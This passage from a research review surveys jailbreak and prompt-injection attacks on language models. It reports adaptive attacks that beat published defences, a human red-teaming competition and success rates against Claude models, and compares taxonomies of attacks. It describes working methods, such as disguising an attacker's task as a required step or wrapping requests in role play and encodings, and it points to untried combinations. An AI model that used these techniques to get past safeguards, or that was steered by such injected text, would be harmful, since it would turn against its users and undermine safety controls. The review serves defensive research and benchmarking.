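| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's task | Search | 95% or more |
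| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a different task | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The adapted attacks did far better than fixed ones. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test set in which an AI agent uses tools such as email for a user. The search attack reached 96% there. The successful inputs were mostly ordinary-looking text. Many presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user, and they contained nothing obviously harmful for a filter to detect.

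PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The search's success rate also depended on the agent's underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this. Google and OpenAI have since released successors to both models.

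Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. They argue that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model, that converting embeddings back to tokens loses accuracy, and that the attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning. They base these reasons on the wider literature and their own experience, because in this study they ran a gradient attack on only one defence. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, two percentage points less than reinforcement learning on the same defence.

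The study's results can't be used to rank the four families. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and followed that defence's own test procedure, so the requests, the scoring and the definition of success vary from row to row. Reinforcement learning's three perfect results and the 71% against PIGuard come from different problems. The researchers say the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They set out to show that a defence can look strong against fixed attacks and fail against one designed for it, which takes only one successful attack per defence.

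### People against a search program

The human attackers beat all 40 challenges in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Every challenge involved prompt injection in AgentDojo. Entrants wrote text that the agent would read while doing a user's task, then watched its reasoning and tool use. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so entrants had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

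People and the search attack were both tested on 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, so people collectively scored 100%, while the search scored 69%. The comparison favours people partly because up to about 500 of them tried each scenario, while the search had one run. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results vary a lot from run to run.

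The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. People also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, whereas the program treated every scenario alike.

The share of submissions that succeeded is weak evidence about either the entrants or the defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded in one challenge without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded in the same challenge with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More probably, different people entered the two versions, or the same people tried harder in one. Entrants didn't know which challenges had a defence.

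### Adaptive search and fixed disguises on Claude models

The most recent models in any of these studies are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Franco (2026) tested for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2, have since superseded all three.

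The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight Qwen model without safety training wrote the attacks. Franco ran TAP, PAIR, the one-step persuasion attack PAP, and a set of six fixed disguises, including encodings, split text and a standard role-play template. Five models from five companies judged the apparent successes, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four agreed.

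| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The rows use different units. TAP's rate is per request, with each attempt a whole search using several prompts, while the disguises' rate is per prompt, with six prompts for each request. Dividing the disguises' 80 successes on Opus 4.8 by the number of requests gives at most 1.0%, and the same calculation for Fable 5 gives 0.2%. Measured per request, TAP's lead over the disguises on Opus 4.8 shrinks from about 50-fold to about eightfold, and it remains large on both models.

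Much of the gap may come from writing a new text for each request, although Franco attributes it to adaptation. About half of TAP's successes on the two Fable models came in its first round, before the attacker had received any replies. PAP, which doesn't use replies at all, did nearly as well as TAP on Fable 5.1. The fixed disguises apply the same change to every request, and safety training can cover a known change much more easily than a new argument.

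Fable 5's attack success rates are low partly because it often returned no text. On the requests in TAP and PAP, it returned some text 56.1% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Excluding empty replies brings TAP's success rates much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's rates stay far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion. But an empty reply protects a user as well as a refusal does, and excluding empty replies may remove the requests that Fable 5 handled best, so the unadjusted rates better indicate what an attacker would obtain.

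Fable 5.1 looks less safe than Fable 5, but Franco tested it with a newer Qwen model as the attacker. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both TAP and PAP, and that TAP's rate was the same for both Fable models once he excluded empty replies. However, his TAP figures, 9.7% and 12.1%, are not quite the same. Hong and colleagues' ABJAttack experiment also shows that changing the attacker model can make a large difference. PAP's rise from 0.42% to 7.63% is large enough that Fable itself probably changed, but nobody has rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

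The judging rule also affects how the models rank. On TAP and PAP together, attacks succeed most often against Opus 4.8 if only one or two of the five judges must confirm a success, and against Fable 5.1 if three or more must. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the answers it judged, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges and reported success rates of 11.5% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. The five-judge rule gives 8.5% and 5.0%.

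FAR.AI found no universal attack on Fable 5. Franco's 620 confirmed successes on that model do not contradict this, because each of his attacks had to work on only one request. The models were also vulnerable in different subject areas. In cybersecurity, TAP and PAP together succeeded on 9.2% of attempts with Opus 4.8, 0.3% with Fable 5 and 1.2% with Fable 5.1. On misinformation, the attack success rate was highest for Fable 5, at 21.7%.

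## How surveys have classified the attacks

Different surveys sort attacks by the access they need, by how the attacker produces the prompt, or by the weakness in the model or the safeguard that the attack gets past. In Hong and colleagues' matched tests, leaving out a single method could change which group of attacks did best, so a claim about "encoding attacks" or "search attacks" depends on which methods are in that group.

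### Access to the target

Yi and colleagues first classify attacks by the attacker's access to the target model. White-box attacks use the target's gradients, use its logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities) or fine-tune it. Black-box attacks put the request into a ready-made setting such as a story, rewrite it in another language or a cipher, or use an attacker model to write the prompt.

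Classifying attacks by the access they require helps a provider see who could carry out each one, but some attacks require more than one kind of access. Yi and colleagues' gradient-based group includes a method that runs GCG on an open model and uses the closed target's responses to choose among the best candidates. This method requires white-box access to the open model and black-box access to the target, so it doesn't fit under a single label.

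The subcategories are less reliable and don't consistently show which attacks need gradients. Yi et al. list the random search of Andriushchenko et al. under gradient-based attacks, although it uses no gradients, and COLD-Attack under logits-based attacks, although it follows a gradient at every step.

### How the attacker produces the prompt

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, sort attacks on text models under five headings: gradient-based, evolutionary, demonstration-based, rule-based and multi-agent. Three more headings cover models that also take images. (The abstract counts seven types, one fewer than the headings.)

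*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into six families. The current version of the review covers research up to 2026.

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Human-crafted | Personas, ciphers, gradual escalation |
| Optimisation-based | GCG, PAIR, GPTFuzzer |
| Model-exploiting | Poisoned training data, changes to the model's activations |
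| Cross-modal and cross-lingual | Text hidden in images, rare languages |
| Agent-driven | AI systems that plan and carry out the attack themselves |
| Reasoning-exploiting | Tampering with the reasoning a model writes before it answers |

Peng and colleagues say they sort attacks by method of generation, but only some of the families fit that description. "Cross-lingual" describes the prompt's language, and "reasoning-exploiting" describes the part of the target under attack. If a person translates a request into a rare language by hand, the attack is both human-crafted and cross-lingual.

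The distinction between optimisation and agent-driven attacks is also slight. PAIR is in the optimisation family, even though its attacker model works without human help. Peng and colleagues' agent-driven family includes a study in which reasoning models persuaded other models to give harmful answers, with an overall success rate of 97.14%. The main difference is that PAIR's program sets the steps and the scoring, while the reasoning models plan their own conversations.

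The same family includes "investigator agents", which researchers train by reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. The agents discovered readable strategies such as repetition, and some with a billion parameters succeeded against much larger models. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these agents do not fit neatly into one family of their classification, because the agents use optimisation to find the kind of prompt a person might write.

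Peng and colleagues list the genetic AutoDAN, a well-known method, under "gradient-based token optimization", although it uses no gradients.

### The weakness that the attack exploits

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* starts from the model's training instead of the attacker's method. In its framework, every possible answer has two scores from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. Wei and colleagues' competing objectives occur where the helpful and harmful training examples overlap, and their mismatched generalisation occurs in the areas that safety training did not cover.

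The taxonomy's third weakness is a lack of robustness. Where safety training covered harmful requests too sparsely, a small change to the input can switch the model from refusing to answering. GCG exploits this weakness. A fourth category holds mixed attacks, including Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, which exploits all three weaknesses. Its random suffix exploits the lack of robustness, and its hand-written template exploits the other two.

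A label of this kind is a hypothesis about why an attack works. The taxonomy classifies prefilling as mismatched generalisation, on the grounds that safety training did not cover answers that begin harmfully. By Wei and colleagues' definitions, prefilling looks more like competing objectives. Both accounts are plausible, and it is hard to choose between them without seeing the training data.

The taxonomy's treatment of PAIR and TAP is harder to defend. It lists TAP under robustness, but under competing objectives it describes a method that matches PAIR, in which an attacker model with special instructions writes prompts until one works or the budget runs out. PAIR is a special case of TAP, so the two should exploit the same weaknesses.

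The taxonomy's most useful distinction for choosing defences is within mismatched generalisation, between attacks that disguise the input and attacks that control the output. A developer can check disguised text both before and after the model processes it. Checking the request is little help when the attacker controls the output, for example by prefilling the answer or changing how the software samples tokens, so the provider has to withhold those controls.

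### Several labels for one attack

An attack might ask the cooking assistant to play a chef who writes out the onion soup recipe in Base64. A survey that allows only one label per attack would classify this as either role play or encoding. Hong and colleagues give each attack every label that fits, so they would record both.

One survey uses separate lists of labels for attack techniques and model weaknesses. It gives more than one technique label to 16 of the 20 attacks it tests. GCG, for example, counts as both suffix manipulation and gradient-based optimisation. Because an attack can have several labels, a developer who wants to know which attacks a Base64 decoder might stop can find the chef attack as well as the plain encodings.

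Because an attack can have several labels, the groups overlap. One very successful attack can raise the average for every label it has, so a difference between two labels' averages may come from a few attacks that have one label but not the other.

Some labels are also too broad to be informative. Hong and colleagues define "conditional compliance" as a weakness in which a model gives unsafe answers only under particular conditions. They apply it to ten of the 20 attacks, including PAIR, GCG and every other attack that needs white-box access. But almost any jailbreak fits that description, since the model refuses the plain request and answers the altered one. Hong and colleagues caution that labels alone do not establish why an attack succeeds.

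Reinforcement learning has its own technique label, under black-box optimisation, but none of the 20 attacks has that label. Hong and colleagues left out methods that need a specially fine-tuned attacker model, because the results are hard to reproduce without the same training. Their tests therefore do not compare trained attackers with other attacks.

### Search and disguise as separate axes

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, separate how an attack searches for a prompt from how the prompt disguises the request. They had AI agents turn published papers into working code for 30 attacks, counting variants separately. Under each paper's own settings, the new versions' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with errors in both directions that nearly cancelled out. Every attack has one label for search and one for disguise.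 Counting the attacks with each pair of labels gives this grid:

| Search | Rewording | Story, role or report | Code or other formal structure | Hidden text to reconstruct | Several disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one prompt | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Random variants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Adaptive, but ignores the target's replies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided by the target's replies | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

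The axes are independent by definition, but the attacks are spread unevenly across them. Only 12 of the 20 cells contain an attack. Five attacks, including PAIR and TAP, combine guided search with a story or role.

Average success rates by search type or by disguise are hard to interpret because the attacks don't combine the two evenly. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge. Guided search had the highest average success rate of the search types, at 60.3%. Among disguises, formal structure had the highest, at 66.0%, followed by stories, roles and reports at 60.1%. But five of the six guided attacks use a story, role or report, so it's unclear how much of their success comes from the search and how much from the disguise. It would be fairer to compare those five with the four one-prompt attacks that also use a story, role or report. The figure for formal structure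 comes from only three attacks, none of which uses search.

A group's higher average can again depend on one or two methods. On GPT-5.1, random variants had an average success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for guided search. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the best type of search depends on the target. But two of the five random-variant attacks are versions of one method, JAIL-CON, and succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests. If the average weights all five equally, the other three averaged 23.5%.

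A trained attacker's place on the grid's search axis depends on whether the label describes its training or its use. During reinforcement learning, the attacker uses the target's replies to search, but afterwards it may write a single prompt with no search.

### One mechanism per attack

A standard benchmark needs rules that let different people classify an attack the same way. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a taxonomy with four families, divided into eight categories and then into 17 mechanisms. Each attack goes under the single mechanism that contributes most to its effect. For example, a prompt that asks the model to play a chef who writes in Base64 would have to go under either role play or encoding.

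The taxonomy covers attacks that consist of one text prompt sent by someone with black-box access. Maple and colleagues keep it separate from the list of hazards, such as violent crime or privacy violations, so they can test any mechanism with any hazard.

Each attack has a single label, so none counts twice and coverage is easy to state. This release has 12 attacks, with at least one for each of the eight categories. Maple and colleagues left one attack out of the results because of a problem with the judge, so the results can cover at most 11 of the 17 mechanisms. Across eight open-weight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role-play attacks, template attacks and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format had the highest success rates.

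Maple and colleagues don't publish the attacks themselves, which makes it harder for developers to train against the test and for attackers to copy the attacks. The public therefore can't check whether each attack is labelled correctly, though approved auditors can.

### An audit of 2,521 attacks

Most surveys classify a few dozen or a few hundred papers by hand. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, May 2026) used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers, then merged them into 2,521 groups, each meant to represent one attack.

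Merging duplicates was difficult because papers use many names for the same attack. GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259. Counting distinct names would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks.

Iyer and colleagues sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, or end points. Of these, 430 are types of attack, in five categories that include jailbreaking and prompt injection. The other 77 are ways of generating attacks, such as GCG and PAIR. The researchers added 106 of the 507 leaves as placeholders for attacks that seemed possible but did not appear in any of the papers.

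Classifying attack methods separately from the attacks they produce solves one of the problems with Peng and colleagues' families. GCG is a method, and the adversarial suffix it generates is an attack. A similar suffix found by random search would be the same kind of attack produced by a different method.

A second classification arranges specific attack types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting around safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, extracting private information, and disrupting a service. The six columns are techniques, each defined by the safeguard it gets past. For example, persuasion gets past safety training, and obfuscation gets past input filters.

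Iyer and colleagues classify GCG as obfuscation because they think its suffixes get past input filters. This classification is doubtful because the suffix works more by overcoming the model's refusal than by hiding the request, and Jain and colleagues' simple perplexity filter caught nearly all GCG prompts.

Checks on the classification suggest that aims are easier to agree on than techniques. The researchers had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks. It chose the same row (aim) for 94.5% of them, but the same cell (aim and technique) for only 80.5%. Two people who classified 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. Small differences between columns are therefore not very reliable.

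### What the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues then checked three well-known benchmarks to see which of the 24 cells they test. HarmBench covers four, all in the safety-training row and two only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against AI agents, cover the same two other cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover six cells, or 25% of the grid. None of them tests attacks on the model's internals or attacks that disrupt a service, such as prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT did not fill either gap.

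The 25% is a share of all 24 cells, five of which contain no leaves. One of these empty cells, for extracting information through indirect injection, is among the six that the benchmarks supposedly cover. An injected instruction that makes an agent send out private data probably falls under hijacking in the rules for sorting leaves, but it falls under extraction in the rules for sorting benchmarks. Without the empty cells, the benchmarks cover five of 19, or 26%.

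Coverage of jailbreaks is much better by this measure. The safety-training row has five cells with leaves, and HarmBench tests four of them, which hold 364 of the row's 377 leaves. But a cell counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it. HarmBench has 18 attack methods for those 364 leaves, so it samples the main techniques but doesn't test most of their variants.

### Four attacks in eight schemes

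The table shows where four attacks fall in each scheme: GCG, PAIR, a hand-written prompt that asks for the answer as part of a story, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's headings or definitions rather than listed explicitly.

| Scheme | GCG | PAIR | Fictional framing | Reinforcement-learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
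| Yi and colleagues | White-box, gradient-based | Black-box, generation by a language model* | Black-box, template completion* | Black-box, generation by a language model* |
| Jin and colleagues | Gradient-based* | Multi-agent* | Demonstration-based or rule-based* | No heading of its own |
| Peng and colleagues | Optimisation-based | Optimisation-based | Human-crafted* | Agent-driven |
| *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* | Robustness | Competing objectives* | Competing objectives | Depends on the prompts it learns to write* |
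| Hong and colleagues (techniques) | Suffix manipulation; gradient-based optimisation | Generation by a language model; multi-agent | Concealed intent; behavioural weakness | Reinforcement learning |
| Fang and colleagues | Outside the scheme | Guided search; story, role or report | One prompt; story, role or report | Guided search in training; disguise varies* |
| Maple and colleagues | Search outside the scheme; a finished suffix could have a label* | Depends on the finished prompt* | Role play and templates* | Depends on the finished prompt* |
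| Iyer and colleagues | Attack generation; suffix under obfuscation | Attack generation; column depends on the prompt* | Jailbreaking; persuasion* | Attack generation; column depends on the prompt* |

Peng and colleagues' review groups GCG and PAIR together because both improve a prompt step by step, while Yi and colleagues put them on opposite sides of their main division. Both placements are correct because the two surveys classify attacks by different criteria.

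The last two columns can also describe the same prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained attacker, for example, relied heavily on fiction. A filter could not distinguish its prompts from ones a person had written.

### Gradient, reinforcement-learning and prompt-engineering attacks

The common division into gradient, reinforcement-learning and prompt-engineering attacks has a similar problem, because an attack can fit more than one category. "Gradient" refers to the signal that guides a search, "reinforcement learning" to a way of training, and "prompt engineering" usually to readable text that a person or a language model has worded to get a result. The next table separates these terms.

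| Attack | What the search uses from the target | What the search changes | Finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | The suffix | Mostly nonsense |
| Gradient-based AutoDAN | Gradients | The suffix | Readable |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search | Output probabilities | The suffix | Readable template with a nonsense suffix |
| PAIR | Replies | The prompt | Readable |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Replies | The attacker model's weights | Readable |
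| Copied persona prompt | Nothing | Nothing | Readable |

Jailbreak-R1 uses reinforcement learning to produce the kind of text associated with prompt engineering. Random search uses neither gradients nor reinforcement learning, and only its template, not its suffix, is prompt engineering.

Gradient-based and reinforcement-learning attacks can also overlap. Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG scores sampled answers with a judge, as a reinforcement-learning method would, and uses the target's gradients to choose tokens. Their paper's title names REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. But the method trains no attacker model, and each search still produces a suffix.

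The word "gradient" is ambiguous because reinforcement learning also uses gradients, though with respect to the attacker model's weights. A clearer name for the first category would be "attacks guided by the target's gradients".

### AdvPrompter as a hard case

AdvPrompter is a language model trained to write readable suffixes. Its training alternates between searching for suffixes and fine-tuning on them. For each request, the search chooses among tokens generated by AdvPrompter to find a suffix that makes the target model more likely to begin its response by complying. AdvPrompter then learns from these suffixes by ordinary fine-tuning. Once trained, it can write a suffix for a new request without another search, so each new attack takes much less computation, as noted in the domain-based taxonomy.

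AdvPrompter's search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. Training computes gradients only for the attacker's own weights. The taxonomy lists AdvPrompter among white-box attacks, but that column also includes grey-box access, and the search method is labelled "algorithmic" rather than "gradient".

None of the three categories fits it well. It isn't a gradient attack in GCG's sense. It resembles reinforcement learning because the attacker improves by learning from the best of its own suggestions, but the update is plain imitation, with no reward. Its suffixes are readable, as in prompt engineering, but they come from a token search rather than being written by hand.

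AmpleGCG, which Hong and colleagues list as a suffix attack, is a clearer example of overlap between gradient attacks and trained attacker models. Its developers used GCG, which relies on the target model's gradients, to collect successful suffixes, then trained a model to generate more like them. The finished generator works without those gradients, so AmpleGCG can be classified as a gradient attack by how it was built or as an attacker model by how it is used.

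### The case for keeping three groups

Despite these problems, the division is a rough guide to what an attacker needs. Gradient-based attacks require white-box access to some model, software that can compute gradients, and often a lot of computing for each search. Reinforcement learning requires only black-box access to the target, but also the skill and hardware to train a model. This takes a lot of work up front, but the trained model can then be used for many requests. Someone who writes or copies a prompt may need only a chat window, so a company worried about casual misuse can reasonably begin with prompt-engineering attacks.

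The division also matches how the research developed. GCG grew out of attacks on text classifiers and trained attackers out of work on automated testing, so methods within each group share many design problems. These are good reasons to explain the methods group by group.

This classification is a weaker guide to the resources an attack needs than it first appears. A universal suffix has much the same pattern of resource use as a trained attacker, and best-of-N sampling needs no skill in writing prompts but can take thousands of queries.

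The division is also a poor guide to which defences will work. In Chu and colleagues' tests, whether a prompt got past the filters depended more on its text than on whether gradients had produced it.

Separate axes handle these cases better because each attack gets one label on each axis. They also let a researcher change one thing at a time, for example by keeping the disguise fixed and adding feedback from the target. But they need more data. Fang and colleagues sorted 30 attacks by four types of search and five disguises, which left eight of the 20 cells empty and six with only one attack. Finer labels are also harder to apply consistently, as the disagreements over Iyer and colleagues' cells suggest.

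The three groups therefore work best as an introduction to the methods. Comparisons of success rates should use the separate axes, because otherwise a difference between "gradient" and "prompt-engineering" attacks may come from the attacker's access to the model, the number of attempts or the readability of the prompt.

### Choosing a scheme

Schemes that describe the finished text are the most useful for defences that inspect a prompt. The domain-based taxonomy groups its robustness attacks by access, readability and whether they alter the request or add to it. It leaves out the search method because a defence against a particular search is harder to build. A filter that looks for unusual text can stop a nonsense suffix whether gradients or random changes produced it. Iyer and colleagues' columns also name the safeguard that each technique gets past, though their placement of GCG shows that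 these labels can be wrong.

The search does matter to a provider that monitors its accounts. The provider can look for the repeated failed attempts of PAIR or best-of-N sampling, but it cannot see a GCG search run on a downloaded model. Yi and colleagues' division of attacks by access is a good start for monitoring, as long as the provider also considers which model the attacker searched on.

People planning a test need a scheme that reveals gaps. In Fang and colleagues' grid, for instance, no attack combines guided search with code or another formal structure. Formal structure was the most successful disguise even without a search, so a tester might try combining the two next. Iyer and colleagues' larger grid suits a company that also has to consider agents, private data and service failures. Neither grid shows how often real attackers use a technique, so an empty cell may not deserve as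 much effort as a crowded one.

Whether published results should give each attack one label or several depends on the claim. A benchmark that reports what share of known mechanisms it covers needs a rule like MLCommons', which counts each attack once. A study of why attacks succeed should use several labels, as Hong and colleagues do, because a single label leaves out too much information. In either case, a short description of each attack is more informative than its category. Describing an attack as "PAIR, with Mixtral as the attacker, black-box access and up to 90 queries per request" instead of "prompt-engineering attack" lets readers see what they would need to repeat the result.
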